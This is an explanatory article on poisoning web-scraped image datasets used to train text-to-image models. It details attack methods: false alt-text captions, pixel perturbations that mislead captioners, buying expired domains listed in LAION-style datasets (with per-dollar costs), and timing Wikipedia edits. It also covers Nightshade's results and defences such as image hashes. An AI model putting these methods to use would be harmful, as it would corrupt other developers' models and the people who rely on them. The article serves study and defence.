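# Data poisoning of web-scraped image datasets and its cost to text-to-image model development

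## How text-to-image models get their images and captions

Text-to-image models, such as Stable Diffusion, Midjourney and the image generator in ChatGPT, produce pictures from written descriptions called prompts. Developers train these models on hundreds of millions or billions of captioned images, many of them taken from the public web. Data poisoning means adding chosen samples to the training set to change how the trained model behaves, so that a user who asks for a cat, for instance, gets a statue. A poisoner needs only a way to get images into the training set, not access to the developer's computers. In *Nightshade*, Shan, Ding and colleagues (2023) proposed poisoning as a deterrent that artists, film studios and publishers could use against scrapers that ignore their opt-out requests, but vandals could use the same methods. Developers can defend against poisoning, but doing so takes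 money and computing time and means discarding some data.

### What a model learns from a captioned image

Most current systems are diffusion models, which learn to draw by learning to remove noise. The *Qwen-Image Technical Report* (2025), on a 20-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company Alibaba, sets out one current version of the training procedure. A separate network first compresses each training image into a shorter list of numbers, x₀. The training program generates random noise of the same length, x₁, picks a number t between 0 and 1, and blends the two:

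xₜ = t·x₀ + (1 − t)·x₁

At t = 0 the blend is pure noise, and at t = 1 it is the clean image. The model receives the blend, the value of t and the encoded caption, and predicts the direction from the noise to the image, x₀ − x₁. The training program measures the squared distance between the predicted and true directions, then adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce its average across the dataset. To generate a new image, the model starts from fresh noise and follows its predictions step by step, using the user's prompt in place of the caption.

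This procedure does not check whether captions are true. Near t = 0, the blend holds almost no trace of the original image, so the caption is the only clue to what belongs in the picture. The prediction with the smallest average error then points toward the average of all training images with that caption. If one in ten images captioned "cat" shows a statue, the best prediction points a tenth of the way toward statues, and a model that fitted its data perfectly would draw a statue about one time in ten when given that caption.

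In this idealised case, the effect depends on the proportion of false pairs among the pairs for one concept (an object, action or style that a prompt names), however large the rest of the dataset is. Real models fit their data imperfectly and carry over what they learn between related words, so the proportion is only a guide. According to Shan and colleagues, enough false pairs overpower the clean ones, and the model draws the wrong thing when a prompt names that concept.

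### From web page to training set

The best-documented collection of web images is LAION-5B, which the non-profit organisation LAION released in 2022 and whose subsets were used to train Stable Diffusion. Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues (2022) describe in *LAION-5B* how they built it from the archives of Common Crawl, an organisation that has archived the web since 2008 and publishes a snapshot of around 3 billion pages roughly every month. They searched the code of those pages for images that had alt text, the description that screen readers read out to blind users. They collected the address of each image and used its alt text as the caption. They then downloaded the images with about 300 small cloud machines and removed captions of fewer than five characters, files under 5 kilobytes, and images that looked redundant or malicious.

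The team next tested whether each picture matched its text, using CLIP, an OpenAI model trained on 400 million image-text pairs. CLIP converts an image and a piece of text into two lists of numbers in the same space. CLIP similarity is the cosine of the angle between those lists, and a higher score means a better match. Even good pairs score well below 1. *On the Feasibility of Poisoning Text-to-Image AI Models via Adversarial Mislabeling* (Wu, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2025) reports an average of 0.31 for machine-written captions on ordinary images, and gives 0.2 as the customary score below which developers discard a pair.

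LAION itself set stricter thresholds of 0.28 for English captions and 0.26 for the rest, which removed around 90% of some 50 billion candidates and left 5.85 billion. Wu and colleagues cite the LAION-5B paper in support of 0.2, so that figure is best taken as a rule of thumb.

LAION published its results as a public list, without the images. Each entry gives an image's URL, caption, dimensions, CLIP similarity, and automated scores for sexual content and watermarks. This is called a URL-index dataset, though Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) prefer "distributed dataset" in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*. They say maintainers withhold the images because of storage costs, privacy and copyright, and they put the size of the LAION-5B images at several hundred terabytes.

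Every developer who uses the list therefore has to download the images again, perhaps years later, and gets whatever the addresses serve at that time. If a domain name has lapsed, a stranger may have bought it and replaced the image. The caption and CLIP score in the list still refer to the original image. Schuhmann and colleagues recommended LAION-5B for academic research only and did not present it as a finished product.

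After downloading the images, developers filter them again by their own standards. The *Qwen-Image Technical Report* describes seven filtering stages spread over the course of training. The first removes broken files, small images, duplicates, and sexual or violent content. Later stages remove blurred, overexposed or oversaturated pictures, captions that match their images poorly, and images with watermarks or QR codes. The report says the filtering is meant to improve quality and balance, and doesn't mention deliberate tampering. *Visual Generation in the New Era* (2026), a survey of the field, finds similar staged filtering in several industrial reports. It adds that developers increasingly search for pictures of rare subjects because bulk scraping finds too few.

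Most developers now replace or supplement the alt text with descriptions from a captioner, a vision-language model that writes captions for images. This practice is called recaptioning. *LLaDA-Image* (2026) first filters the images, then uses captioners to describe the remaining ones from the image alone, and finally uses a model to compare each caption with its image and remove captions that invent objects or misread visible text.

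A developer can then train a model from scratch, starting with random internal numbers, or continue training an existing model on additional data, which is cheaper. Shan and colleagues put the training of the first version of Stable Diffusion at 150,000 hours of GPU time, or $600,000, and they note that versions 1.4, 1.5 and 2.1 were each trained from an earlier version. Firms such as NovelAI also continue training public models on their own data.

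Some developers still train models from scratch. The *MOSS-Image Technical Report*, published in October 2026 by MOSI Intelligence and Chinese university partners, describes a 5-billion-parameter model trained this way in about 5.1 million steps.

Updating an existing model usually takes far fewer images than training one from scratch, so each poisoned image makes up a larger share of the training data. Wu and colleagues used about 500,000 image-caption pairs to train from scratch and 12,500 to continue training, which made a single false pair's share forty times as large in the smaller set. However, the existing model has already been trained to produce images of a cat, for example, and new data has to override that training.

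### Dirty labels, clean labels and misled captioners

A poison sample is one image-caption pair that harms the model trained on it. In an example from Wu and colleagues that can illustrate every form of poison sample, an attacker wants a model to produce statues when a user types "cat".

The simplest form of poison is dirty-label poison, an unaltered image with a false caption. For example, an attacker posts a photograph of a statue and writes "cat" in the alt text. Ordinary visitors don't see the false caption because browsers show alt text only when an image fails to load. The poison works if the developer trains on the attacker's caption. If a captioning model generates a new caption from the photograph first, it will normally replace "cat" with a description of a statue.

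Clean-label poison has a correct caption. The attacker starts with a photograph of a cat, captioned "cat", and alters its pixels so that the image model in training learns the features of a statue from it. The photograph still looks like a cat to a person, and the captioner still captions it as one. The difficult step is computing the alteration, which requires some knowledge of how the image model represents images. Wu and colleagues expect samples computed for one model to have little effect on others, but Shan and colleagues, who developed the best-known attack of this type, report that theirs transfers well to other models.

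Adversarial mislabelling targets the captioner. The attacker alters the statue photograph so that the captioner writes a caption about a cat, while people still see a statue. The developer's own software then produces a false pair, equivalent to a dirty-label sample, without the attacker supplying any text.

Clean-label poison and adversarial mislabelling both depend on a perturbation, a small change to an image's pixels that is computed to mislead a model and is hard for people to see. A digital image stores the red, green and blue of each pixel as whole numbers from 0 to 255. The attacker sets a budget, usually written ε, which is the most that any of those numbers may change. Wu and colleagues use a default of 16/255, so a value of 120 can become anything from 104 to 136. They also tested budgets from 2/255 to 32/255.

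A shift of that size in one color value is slight, but an image of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels contains more than three million such values, and the attacker's software chooses all the changes together. It uses a model's own calculations to find the combination that most alters how the model represents the image. Allowing larger changes gives the software more combinations to choose from but makes the changes easier for people to notice.

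### What developers disclose about their image sources

Whether any of these samples reaches a model depends on where its developer gets images, and public information about this is uneven. The *MOSS-Image Technical Report* gives unusual detail, listing 16 datasets with the number of records in each before and after preprocessing. ReLAION, a cleaned re-release of LAION-5B, contributed 1.95 billion records, of which 1.19 billion remained. Two other public collections, OmniCorpus and DataComp, supplied 1.82 billion and 167 million of the retained records. Together the three account for about 98% of the retained total. LAION-5B, an image index that dates from 2022, is thus still a source of training data for new models in late 2026.

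Other reports describe their sources in broader terms:

- *Mage-Flow* (2026) gives a starting pool of roughly 10 billion image-text pairs from "large-scale open-source datasets", of which about 1.3 billion survived curation.
- *JoyAI-Image* (2026) refers to billions of images from professional photography platforms, web-crawled repositories and internal collections.
- *LLaDA2.0-Uni* (2026) started from over 200 million web images with their original text and kept 140 million.
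- *HunyuanImage 3.0 Technical Report* (2025), from the Chinese company Tencent, gives a pool of over 10 billion raw images. Its image sequences came from the internet and from video frames.
- *Fanar 2.0* (2026), on an Arabic-language system with a far smaller training set of about 480,000 pairs, mentions images from Flickr and Google.

Alibaba's *Qwen-Image Technical Report* divides "billions of image-text pairs" by subject into about 55% nature, 27% design, 13% people and 5% synthetic text images. Its section on data collection names no sources, but a later remark about captions "provided by websites" shows that some of the material came from the web.

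OpenAI, one of the closed developers, refers in general terms in its *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* to diverse datasets, including publicly available information from the internet and information from third-party partners. Wu and colleagues surveyed the documentation of 13 well-known models and found nothing concrete about the training data or captions for three of them: Stability AI's SDXL, Black Forest Labs' FLUX and Shanghai AI Laboratory's Lumina-T2X. The developers of nine of the other ten acknowledged using images from the internet.

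*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 AI companies on 100 disclosure items and found that training data was among the subjects on which they were most opaque. The average score was about 40. Midjourney, one of the most widely used image services, tied with xAI for last place at 14. The items on data include the five largest public datasets a company used and the name of any web crawler. Other items cover subjects such as energy use and whistleblower policy, so Midjourney's score is a sign of general reticence and cannot show how much the company discloses about images in particular.

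California has since required developers to publish documentation of their training data, including its sources, by January 1, 2026, and again with each later release, according to AGORA's *California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)*, an entry in a catalogue of AI legislation. Midjourney responded with its *AB2013 Documentation*, last updated on January 20, 2026, which states that the data is meant to teach its models visual patterns, artistic styles and the relation between pictures and descriptions.

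Keeping image sources secret gives a developer some protection. The attacker in Carlini and colleagues' scenario knows nothing about a developer's operations except the published list of image addresses, and a developer who keeps the list private withholds even that. But secrecy also prevents outside researchers from counting how many of the addresses a stranger could take over, and it does not protect against an attacker who posts altered pictures on sites that crawlers are likely to visit.

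## How an outsider's images enter a scraped dataset

An outsider has two ways to get images into a scraped dataset. The first is to publish them on the web and wait for a crawler to collect them. The outsider can usually write the alt text as well, but can't be sure that anyone will collect the images. The second, split-view poisoning, is to take control of an address that a published dataset already lists and change the picture it serves. Every later download from that address then brings in the new picture, though the outsider has to accept the caption in the list.

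### Posting images where crawlers will find them

Anyone with a website, or an account on a site that crawlers visit, can post a picture without special skill. It enters a dataset only if a crawler visits the page and the picture passes the developer's filters.

Once a dataset's list of links is finished, an outsider cannot add to it. LAION-5B draws on Common Crawl data up to September 2022, and its revision, Re-LAION-5B, adds no links (LAION, 2024). An image posted at a new address today can therefore reach only developers who crawl the web again or use a newer dataset.

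Some artists post pictures treated with poisoning tools. Landymore (2026), in *Engineers Deploy "Poison Fountain" That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems*, describes a project that gives website owners links to corrupted data to hide in their pages. The data is faulty code meant to damage language models, so it does not directly threaten image generators, but site owners could plant pictures in the same way. Nobody outside the AI companies can tell how much of this material ends up in a training set.

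Artists who both poison their images and opt out may cancel the effect of the poison. The most widely used program for downloading listed images is img2dataset, a free tool. According to its documentation on PyPI, it skips any image whose website sends a "noai" or similar instruction, unless the user turns that setting off. If an artist's website sends the instruction, the poisoned image reaches only those img2dataset users who chose to ignore it.

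### Split-view poisoning

Carlini and colleagues at Google, ETH Zurich, NVIDIA and the security firm Robust Intelligence noted that hundreds of earlier papers had assumed an attacker could already alter the training data. They asked whether an attacker could do so without guessing which parts of the web a developer would collect. Their attack works because a URL-index dataset fixes each image's address and caption but not the image itself. A developer who downloads from the list later may therefore see a different image from the one the maintainer saw, which is why the attack is called split-view poisoning.

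The simplest way to gain control of a listed address is to buy its domain name. Owners rent domain names for limited periods. When an owner stops paying to renew one, anyone can register it and take over every address under it. The new owner sets up a server that returns a chosen file whenever someone requests one of the old image addresses. The new owner doesn't need to know who will download the dataset or when, as long as they keep the domain.

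Someone who buys a lapsed domain can't edit the dataset's captions or add entries, but can read the dataset's list of URLs and captions before choosing which domains to buy. An attacker who wants a model to draw statues for "cat" can look for lapsed domains whose images have captions about cats, then serve statues from those addresses. The existing captions then mislabel the new images, which makes them dirty-label poison. Recaptioning the images defeats this simple version, and the attacker would then need a perturbed image.

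People who already own a website can change the images a dataset links to without buying an expired domain. An illustrator whose portfolio entered LAION-5B in 2022 can replace each picture with a poisoned version at the same URL. Other attackers might break into a website, pressure its owner or alter unencrypted traffic on its way to the developer. Carlini and colleagues counted only expired domains in their measurements.

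"Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets Is Practical" describes frontrunning, an attack on datasets built from scheduled copies of a site that anyone can edit. Wikipedia copies its English edition on the 1st and 20th of each month in a predictable order, so an attacker can usually estimate when a given article will be copied to within about half an hour. A false edit made just before then stays in the copy even if a volunteer reverses it minutes later. Using 18 months of edit records, the paper estimates that an attacker could get false material into 6.5% of English articles if Wikipedia's edit limits and bans did not intervene. Frontrunning is mainly a problem for language models, although some image datasets also list pictures from Wikipedia articles.

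### How many images a buyer could control

To measure the exposure, Carlini and colleagues looked up every domain in ten datasets in May and August 2022, each time from two data centres. They counted a domain as expired if all four lookups returned no record of it. They counted an expired domain as buyable if at least one registrar offered it for sale in August 2022, excluding names that a speculator already owned. They ranked the buyable domains by listed images per dollar and calculated how much of each dataset a given budget would buy.

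The table gives their results for five of the ten datasets. LAION-2B-en is the English part of LAION-5B. COYO-700M and LAION-400M are other large collections of captioned web images, and Conceptual Captions 3M is an older, smaller one. FaceScrub contains pictures of celebrities. The last column shows the number of downloads of the whole dataset.

| Dataset and release year | Listed images | On expired domains | Controllable for $1,000 | Downloads per month |
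|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-2B-en (2022) | 2.32 billion | 0.29% | at least 0.01% | at least 7 |
| COYO-700M (2022) | 747 million | 1.51% | at least 0.10% | at least 5 |
| LAION-400M (2021) | 408 million | 0.71% | at least 0.05% | at least 10 |
| Conceptual Captions 3M (2018) | 3.3 million | 1.04% | at least 0.08% | at least 29 |
| FaceScrub (2014) | 0.1 million | 4.51% | at least 0.61% | at least 7 |

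Older datasets generally have more images on expired domains, because the domains' owners have had longer to let them lapse. COYO-700M is an exception. On the day of its release, August 30, 2022, a buyer could already have controlled 0.1% of its images for less than $1,000. Collecting the dataset had taken nearly a year, and some of the first websites scraped had disappeared by then.

Using prices from July 2023, Carlini and colleagues put the cost of controlling at least 0.01% of each dataset at under $60 a year. The caption to their graph says more cautiously that this is "often" the case, but they name LAION-400M and COYO-700M as definite examples. For LAION-400M, the calculation is:

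408,000,000 × 0.0001 = 40,800 images

That comes to almost seven images for each cent. Larger budgets buy fewer images per dollar because the attacker buys the cheapest ones first: $1,000 would buy about 204,000 images from LAION-400M, five times as many for almost seventeen times the money. The attacker also has to pay the fee again each year while waiting for developers to download the dataset.

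Images on expired domains can do harm only if people still download them. To find out whether they do, the team bought six expired domains for each dataset, three that held the most listed images and three chosen at random, and recorded requests from August 2022 onwards. Their server, which returned only "not found" errors, received about 15 million requests a month, many from search engines and other sources unrelated to the datasets. About three quarters of the requests carried the identifying label that img2dataset sends.

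The team counted a computer as downloading a dataset only if it met two conditions. It had to request at least 90% of that dataset's images on the team's six domains, including at least one from each domain. At least half of its requests to those domains also had to be for images in that dataset. For Conceptual Captions 3M, these conditions reduced the count from 2,401 computers a month to 64.

Across all ten datasets, the team found more than 800 downloads that it could have poisoned. The paper gives the monitoring period as twelve months in one place and six in another, so the monthly rate is uncertain. The total is probably an undercount because it misses developers who spread the work over several computers and those who download only part of a dataset. Many people use only part of LAION-2B-en, through smaller selections such as LAION-Aesthetics. However, some of the 800 downloads were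 of face collections, and nobody knows how many of the 800 led to a trained model.

### A test on a CLIP model

Carlini and colleagues also tested whether replacing images but keeping their captions could alter a model. In LAION-400M, they found suitable captions whose images were on domains they could have bought for $1,000 in total. They replaced those images only in their own copy of the dataset, so that nobody else received the poison, and trained OpenCLIP, an open-source version of CLIP, on that copy.

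In one test, the attack aimed to make the model assign a particular picture to the wrong category, using ten categories from the image collection ImageNet. With 1,000 replaced images, or 0.00025% of the dataset, it succeeded 60% of the time. In another test, the attack aimed to make Stable Diffusion's safety filter classify a harmless picture as unsafe, and with 1,000 images it succeeded more than 90% of the time. Each test used about one-fortieth as many images as $60 would buy, though the attacker would also need images with the right captions.

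The experiment shows that an attacker can influence a model without writing any captions. It does not show how many images would change what a text-to-image model draws, because CLIP does not generate images, and misjudging one chosen picture is a much narrower failure than producing a statue whenever anyone asks for a cat. A poisoned CLIP model could still affect image generators indirectly if developers use it to filter their training pairs, but Carlini and colleagues did not test that.

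### The search for real attacks

The method had been available for years, so Carlini and colleagues looked for signs that someone had already used it. They searched for domains that had changed owners since a dataset's release and now served different images.

The original pictures were available for comparison for Conceptual Captions 3M. Among domains with more than ten listed images, a comparison by visual similarity found only one suspicious domain, owned by a speculator whose server answered every image request with an advertisement. An exact comparison of the files found two more, but both still belonged to their original owners, who had briefly let the registration lapse and saved the images in a different format.

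LAION-400M was harder to check because nobody had kept the original files. The team had only the numbers that CLIP had computed from each image in 2021, so it downloaded the images again in April and August 2022 and compared the new numbers with the old. By August, the similarity between the two had fallen below 0.99 for 183 million images, and 4.2 million of the 5.6 million domains served at least one of these images. The team examined a random sample of a few thousand domains, including the 700 with the most changed images, and found nothing malicious.

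Given the search results, it is unlikely that anyone had attacked these two datasets on a large scale by August 2022. The team could have missed a small attack, since they inspected fewer than one in a thousand of LAION-400M's domains. An attacker could also have kept the similarity score high by changing an image only slightly. And the search ended before the paper made the method widely known in 2023.

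### Checking downloads against a hash

Maintainers can prevent split-view poisoning by publishing a cryptographic hash of each image. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length. The same file always gives the same string, while changing a single pixel gives a different one. Nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same SHA-256 hash.

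The maintainer computes the hash of each original image and publishes it next to the address and caption. The developer's download program computes the hash of the file that arrives and discards it if the two hashes differ. The check is quick and catches every change made after the maintainer computed the hash, including changes by a legitimate owner or a hacker.

Hash checks also reject images that have changed harmlessly. Websites often resize or crop pictures, save them in new formats or replace them with sharper versions, all of which change the hash. Carlini and colleagues measured the loss on Conceptual Captions 3M by comparing a 2018 copy with a new download in 2023. Of the 3.3 million original images, 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million had a matching hash.

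A developer who used the check would therefore have discarded 1.8 million images, or 62% of those still available. Expired domains accounted for about 34,000 images in 2022, or 1.04% of the dataset. To guard against a takeover of those domains, the developer would have discarded more than fifty times as many images, almost all of them presumably harmless.

A perceptual hash would keep most of the harmless images, because it summarises how a picture looks and a resized copy has the same or nearly the same hash. COYO-700M's makers published such hashes with their list. But a check that tolerates small changes also tolerates many perturbations. It would stop someone who simply replaced a cat with a statue, but an attacker who knows about the check can adjust the statue image until its perceptual hash matches that of the original.

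Carlini and colleagues suggest that maintainers could keep a public log of each list and its hashes, which would show whether everyone had received the same version and help maintainers remove expired addresses. They also suggest that developers could trust an image-caption pair only if it appeared on many different websites, so that an attacker would have to control many of them. They did not test how well either idea would work or how much data developers would lose. Requiring many copies would presumably discard most pictures that appear on only one site.

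### What LAION and the download tool do now

Carlini and colleagues describe LAION's protection inconsistently. In a note to their table of datasets, they write that LAION-5B's hashes cover only the text of each address and caption, which would not protect the images. In their section on defences, they write that all three parts of LAION-5B, along with LAION-400M and two other datasets, now come with SHA-256 hashes of the images themselves. The accounts probably differ because the table describes LAION-5B before the team warned the maintainers and the later section describes it afterwards.

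LAION's own account supports the later section. LAION says it hashed the LAION-5B images in early 2023, in response to the study, to keep false samples out, although it names the older functions MD5 and SHA-1 instead of SHA-256. The PyPI page for img2dataset also lists LAION-5B as an example of a dataset with hashes of its original images.

Cryptographers have constructed pairs of different files with the same MD5 or SHA-1 hash. The buyer of a lapsed domain has a much harder task, because the replacement image must match the hash of a picture that someone else made. The timing of the hashes may be a bigger weakness, because LAION computed them months after collecting the addresses and does not say whether it used saved copies or downloaded the images again. If it downloaded them again, the hash of any replacement made in the meantime would have been recorded as genuine.

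LAION later used the hashes to find links to suspected child sexual abuse material. It had withdrawn LAION-5B in December 2023, after Stanford researcher David Thiel reported such links in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*. Child protection organisations supplied hashes of known illegal images, and LAION compared these with its own without opening the pictures. It removed 2,236 links and released Re-LAION-5B, with 5.5 billion image-text pairs, on August 30, 2024.

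LAION says the hashes ensure that no unknown images can enter a dataset built from the new list, but this is true only if the developer checks the hashes. Carlini and colleagues added an option to img2dataset that does this. It is off by default. The tool's documentation recommends it to users who want to be "extra safe", but warns that it also rejects some good images that have changed only slightly.

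By default, the tool stores a SHA-256 hash of each file it downloads, without comparing the hash with anything, and then resizes the image. A developer who later wanted to check the collection against LAION's MD5 list would have neither MD5 hashes nor the original files needed to compute them, and would have to download everything again.

LAION's list is still in use. The page for the English part of Re-LAION-5B on Hugging Face, a site that hosts models and datasets, showed 1,781 downloads of the list in the previous month when archived in May 2026, and 4,269 when archived in June. These figures don't show how many users then downloaded the images. Other dataset makers have been slower to respond. Carlini and colleagues checked three more datasets released in 2023, after their paper first appeared, and none had cryptographic hashes.

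### Dead addresses since 2022

No later study appears to have repeated the count of expired domains. More recent work measures how many addresses still return an image. This does not show how many domains a stranger could buy, because an address can also fail when someone deletes the picture or the website blocks download programs.

*A Matched-Budget Audit Framework for Recaptioned Image-Text Supervision Distributions* (2026) gives the largest recent figure, for a download of images from DataComp, one of the sources for MOSS-Image. By April 3, 2026, 76.1% of the addresses processed had returned an image, so at most 23.9% could have been on unregistered domains at that time.

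The true share of DataComp addresses on expired domains was probably far lower. *Towards More Realistic Membership Inference Attacks on Large Diffusion Models* (2023) found that about 10% of LAION-5B links were dead. A year earlier, Carlini and colleagues had found that 0.29% to 0.55% of the dataset's images were on expired domains, depending on which of its three parts they were in. On those figures, roughly one dead link in 18 to 34 was on an expired domain. At that ratio, about 1% of the DataComp addresses would be on expired domains, but this is only a rough guess because it combines different datasets and years.

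A developer filtering a dataset might keep entries whose addresses have failed. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025) compared samples of working and failed addresses from CommonPool, the larger collection from which DataComp's makers selected their images, and found that the failed ones had slightly higher CLIP scores on average. A developer who relied on the listed scores would therefore tend to keep such an entry even after a stranger had replaced the image.

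Developers also need to watch for files that are not images. *Theia* (2026) describes downloading 100,000 images from the address list of an older dataset, Incidents1M. Some servers returned error pages disguised as images, so the program kept a file only if it was complete and intact. When an address failed, the program tried another from the 1.7 million still available, which kept the collection at its planned size. The check would still have accepted an intact image of the wrong thing.

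Buying expired domains is now a large business. The security firm Infoblox counted about 65,000 re-registrations a day in the first half of 2026, close to a fifth of all new registrations, according to TechRadar's *Even dead websites aren't safe*. One group controlled more than 10,000 domains and had spent an estimated $7 million or more on expired names. These buyers want the old sites' visitors and search rankings, and show no sign of targeting image datasets. They probably leave fewer cheap domains for a poisoner to buy, but they may also unintentionally gain control of image addresses listed in datasets.

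### Keeping copies of the images

A maintainer can avoid this problem by storing the images and distributing them directly. *Public Domain 12M* (2024) describes a dataset that does this because other people can change what links on the open web lead to. Its makers can distribute the images because they understand them all to be in the public domain. Carlini and colleagues call central storage the simplest defence but consider it unrealistic for most large datasets.

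Developers can get some of the same protection by downloading a dataset once and keeping their copy. According to the img2dataset documentation, ten machines took seven days to download the 5.8 billion images in LAION-5B, which filled 240 terabytes. Someone who buys a domain after the download can't alter the stored copy, but any poisoned images already downloaded remain in it.

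## Why a few hundred images can change one concept

Earlier research measured poison as a share of the whole training set. Shan and colleagues cite findings that an attacker must supply more than 5% of an image classifier's training data to plant a hidden trigger and more than 20% to lower its overall accuracy. For a model trained on a billion images, that would mean 50 to 200 million poison samples. All the expired domains in LAION-2B-en held fewer than 7 million images in 2022, so buying every one of them would have given an attacker far too few.

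An attacker who targets a single concept, such as "dog", only has to outweigh the clean images of dogs and closely related things. These images make up a very small part of any large dataset, a property that Shan and colleagues call concept sparsity.

### How rare any one concept is

The team measured each concept's word frequency, the share of captions in which it appears. They used LAION-Aesthetic, a selection of 600 million image-text pairs from LAION-5B, found 22,833 valid English words in its captions, and treated every noun as a concept. More than 92% of the concepts each had a word frequency below 0.04%, or fewer than 240,000 images.

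The word frequency of "dog" leaves out captions that say "puppy" or "hound". The team therefore also measured semantic frequency, which adds up the captions for a noun and its related nouns. They counted two nouns as related if CLIP placed them about as close together as typical synonyms. Even on this broader count, more than 92% of concepts were linked to less than 0.2% of the dataset, or 1.2 million images.

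The table gives both measures for three words that Midjourney users often type, with the percentages converted into numbers of images.

| Concept | Word frequency | Images | Semantic frequency | Images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| portrait | 0.17% | 1.02 million | 3.28% | 19.7 million |
| dragon | 0.049% | 294,000 | 0.104% | 624,000 |
| alien | 0.0087% | 52,200 | 0.012% | 72,000 |

Popular prompt words have tens of thousands of training images or more. The paper's abstract gives a figure "on the order of thousands" per concept, which may be true of the rarest nouns. Including related words multiplies the count by 19 for "portrait" but only doubles it for "dragon".

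Both measures count captions, not what the images show. A photograph of a dog captioned "our week in Wales" is therefore not counted under "dog", and it does little to teach a model what "dog" means.

### A test with false captions

Shan and colleagues tested the idea with dirty-label poison before they developed Nightshade, their method for poisoning images that keep a correct caption. They chose 121 concepts (91 objects and 30 art styles) and picked an unrelated concept to replace each one. To attack "dog", for example, they paired captions that mention dogs with pictures of cats.

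They trained one model from scratch on a million image-caption pairs from the Conceptual Captions dataset. Each version took eight days to train on one NVIDIA A100 processor. They also continued training three finished models, Stable Diffusion 2, SDXL and DeepFloyd, on 100,000 pairs from LAION with the poison mixed in.

The team then generated 1,000 images of the targeted concept with each poisoned model and used CLIP to sort them into the 91 objects or 30 styles. The poison success rate is the share of images that CLIP placed in a wrong category. This rate can be as high as 8% even for unpoisoned models, because they also make mistakes. Volunteers also rated how accurately the prompt described each image on a five-point scale, and the team counted the two lowest ratings as successful attacks. A badly deformed image of a dog can count as a success on either measure, even if it looks nothing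 like a cat.

| Training | Poison samples | Success by CLIP | Success by human rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch, 1 million pairs | 500 | 77% | 82% |
| From scratch, 1 million pairs | 1,000 | 92% | 98% |
| Update of a finished model, 100,000 pairs | 750 | 85% | 85% |
| Update of a finished model, 100,000 pairs | 1,000 | over 90% | over 90% |

With 500 samples, the example images from the updated SDXL model showed only weak effects. Styles were easier to corrupt than objects, probably because a style covers the whole picture and an object only part of it. In a test on 15 objects, the attack worked better on rarer concepts, and semantic frequency predicted its success better than word frequency.

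In the model trained from scratch, the average concept had 2,260 related clean pairs. The 500 poison samples made up 18% of the pairs for that concept, yet they spoiled about three quarters of the images the model generated of it. A model that reproduced its training data in proportion would have failed about 18% of the time.

One likely reason is that the 2,260 pairs include captions with related words, so the poison made up a larger share of the captions that used the exact word. Another is that clean images of a subject vary widely and shift the model in different ways, while the poison images for a concept all shift it toward the same replacement. Shan and colleagues give this second explanation in describing how they made Nightshade more potent than plain false captions.

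### From 100,000 images to billions

The updated models had already learned each concept from an average of 986,000 clean images, and 750 false pairs were still enough to spoil most of their output. The size of the update helps to explain this. Shan and colleagues give the frequency of "dog" as 0.1%, so 100,000 pairs would contain only about 100 clean "dog" images:

100,000 × 0.001 = 100

At that rate, 500 poison samples outnumber the clean images five to one, and 1,000 outnumber them ten to one. The imbalance may have been greater, because the paper's main text says the updates used 100,000 pairs but its appendix says 50,000, which would contain only about 50 clean "dog" images.

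The result shows that a small, heavily poisoned update can override what a model learned from a much larger clean dataset. This is a realistic danger for a company that adapts a public model with a small set of new images, especially if those images come from a few sites where poisoners are active.

But the researchers placed the poison directly in the update, while an outsider first has to get it through the developer's selection. If a developer drew 100,000 pairs at random from the 5.85 billion in LAION-5B, an attacker would need to control about 0.75% of them, or 44 million images, to get 750 into the sample. The small sample therefore doesn't help an attacker who knows only that the developer draws from a huge dataset.

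Training from scratch on a billion images is harder to poison. If 0.1% of the images were labeled "dog", the dataset would contain a million clean "dog" images, and 500 false pairs would be 0.05% of the pairs on that subject. To match the 18% share in the from-scratch test, an attacker would need about 220,000 false pairs, and more if related words such as "puppy" also count. Shan and colleagues did not train any model from scratch on more than about a million pairs plus the clean images they added in one experiment, so their results do not directly give a figure for a billion images.

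Buyers of expired domains face a further limit because they can replace images but can't write new captions. If 0.29% of a dataset's images are on expired domains, then on average about 0.29% of its images captioned "dog" are too, and someone who bought all those domains could replace only that share. The share can be higher for a rare subject whose images are concentrated on a few specialist sites. People who post new images don't face this limit, since they can add as many image-caption pairs about one concept as crawlers will collect.

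### Number or proportion

These calculations assume that the proportion of poison matters more than the number of poison samples. Shan and colleagues tested this by adding clean LAION images of related concepts to the data for the model they trained from scratch. The number of Nightshade images needed for a 90% success rate rose linearly with the number of related clean images, averaging 2% of that number.

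If the same ratio held for training from scratch on all of LAION-Aesthetic, an attacker would need about 1,400 images for "alien", 12,500 for "dragon" and 394,000 for "portrait". These figures are rough because they extrapolate from an average for a much smaller model, and they assume optimised images. An attacker would need many times more ordinary images with false captions. On these estimates, "a few hundred images" is a fair description only for small training runs or rare concepts.

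The relevant proportion is the share of poisoned images in the current training run, because each update adjusts the model using only its own images. The 986,000 clean images from earlier training affect the model's starting point, but the update doesn't include them, so they can't correct a false association as it forms.

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), by researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and other institutions, found that an attack on a language model needed roughly the same number of poisoned documents even when the model and its training set were larger. If the same held for image models, a larger dataset would not protect developers from poisoning.

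The two results may differ because the attacks work differently. The language-model experiments taught models to respond to a trigger phrase that ordinary text does not contain, so adding clean text provided no competing examples of the phrase and did little to dilute the poison. An attack on "dog" has to outweigh the clean images of dogs, and a larger scrape contains more of them.

In an image attack on a very rare term, a fixed number of poison samples could be enough whatever the size of the dataset, which would be closer to the language-model case. An obscure illustrator might have 50 pictures online, and a developer who doubled the size of a scrape would not find another 50. Neither Shan and colleagues nor the language-model researchers tested this on an image generator.

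### When many concepts are poisoned at once

Although poisoning one concept leaves a model's output for most other prompts intact, poisoning hundreds can ruin its output in general. Shan and colleagues added 100 Nightshade images for each of a growing number of randomly chosen nouns to the data for an SDXL update. They then measured the CLIP similarity between images and prompts, which averaged 0.33 for the clean model. It fell to 0.24 with 250 poisoned concepts and to 0.21 with 500, close to the 0.20 that random noise scores. Even prompts as general as "a person" and "a painting" produced what looked like noise.

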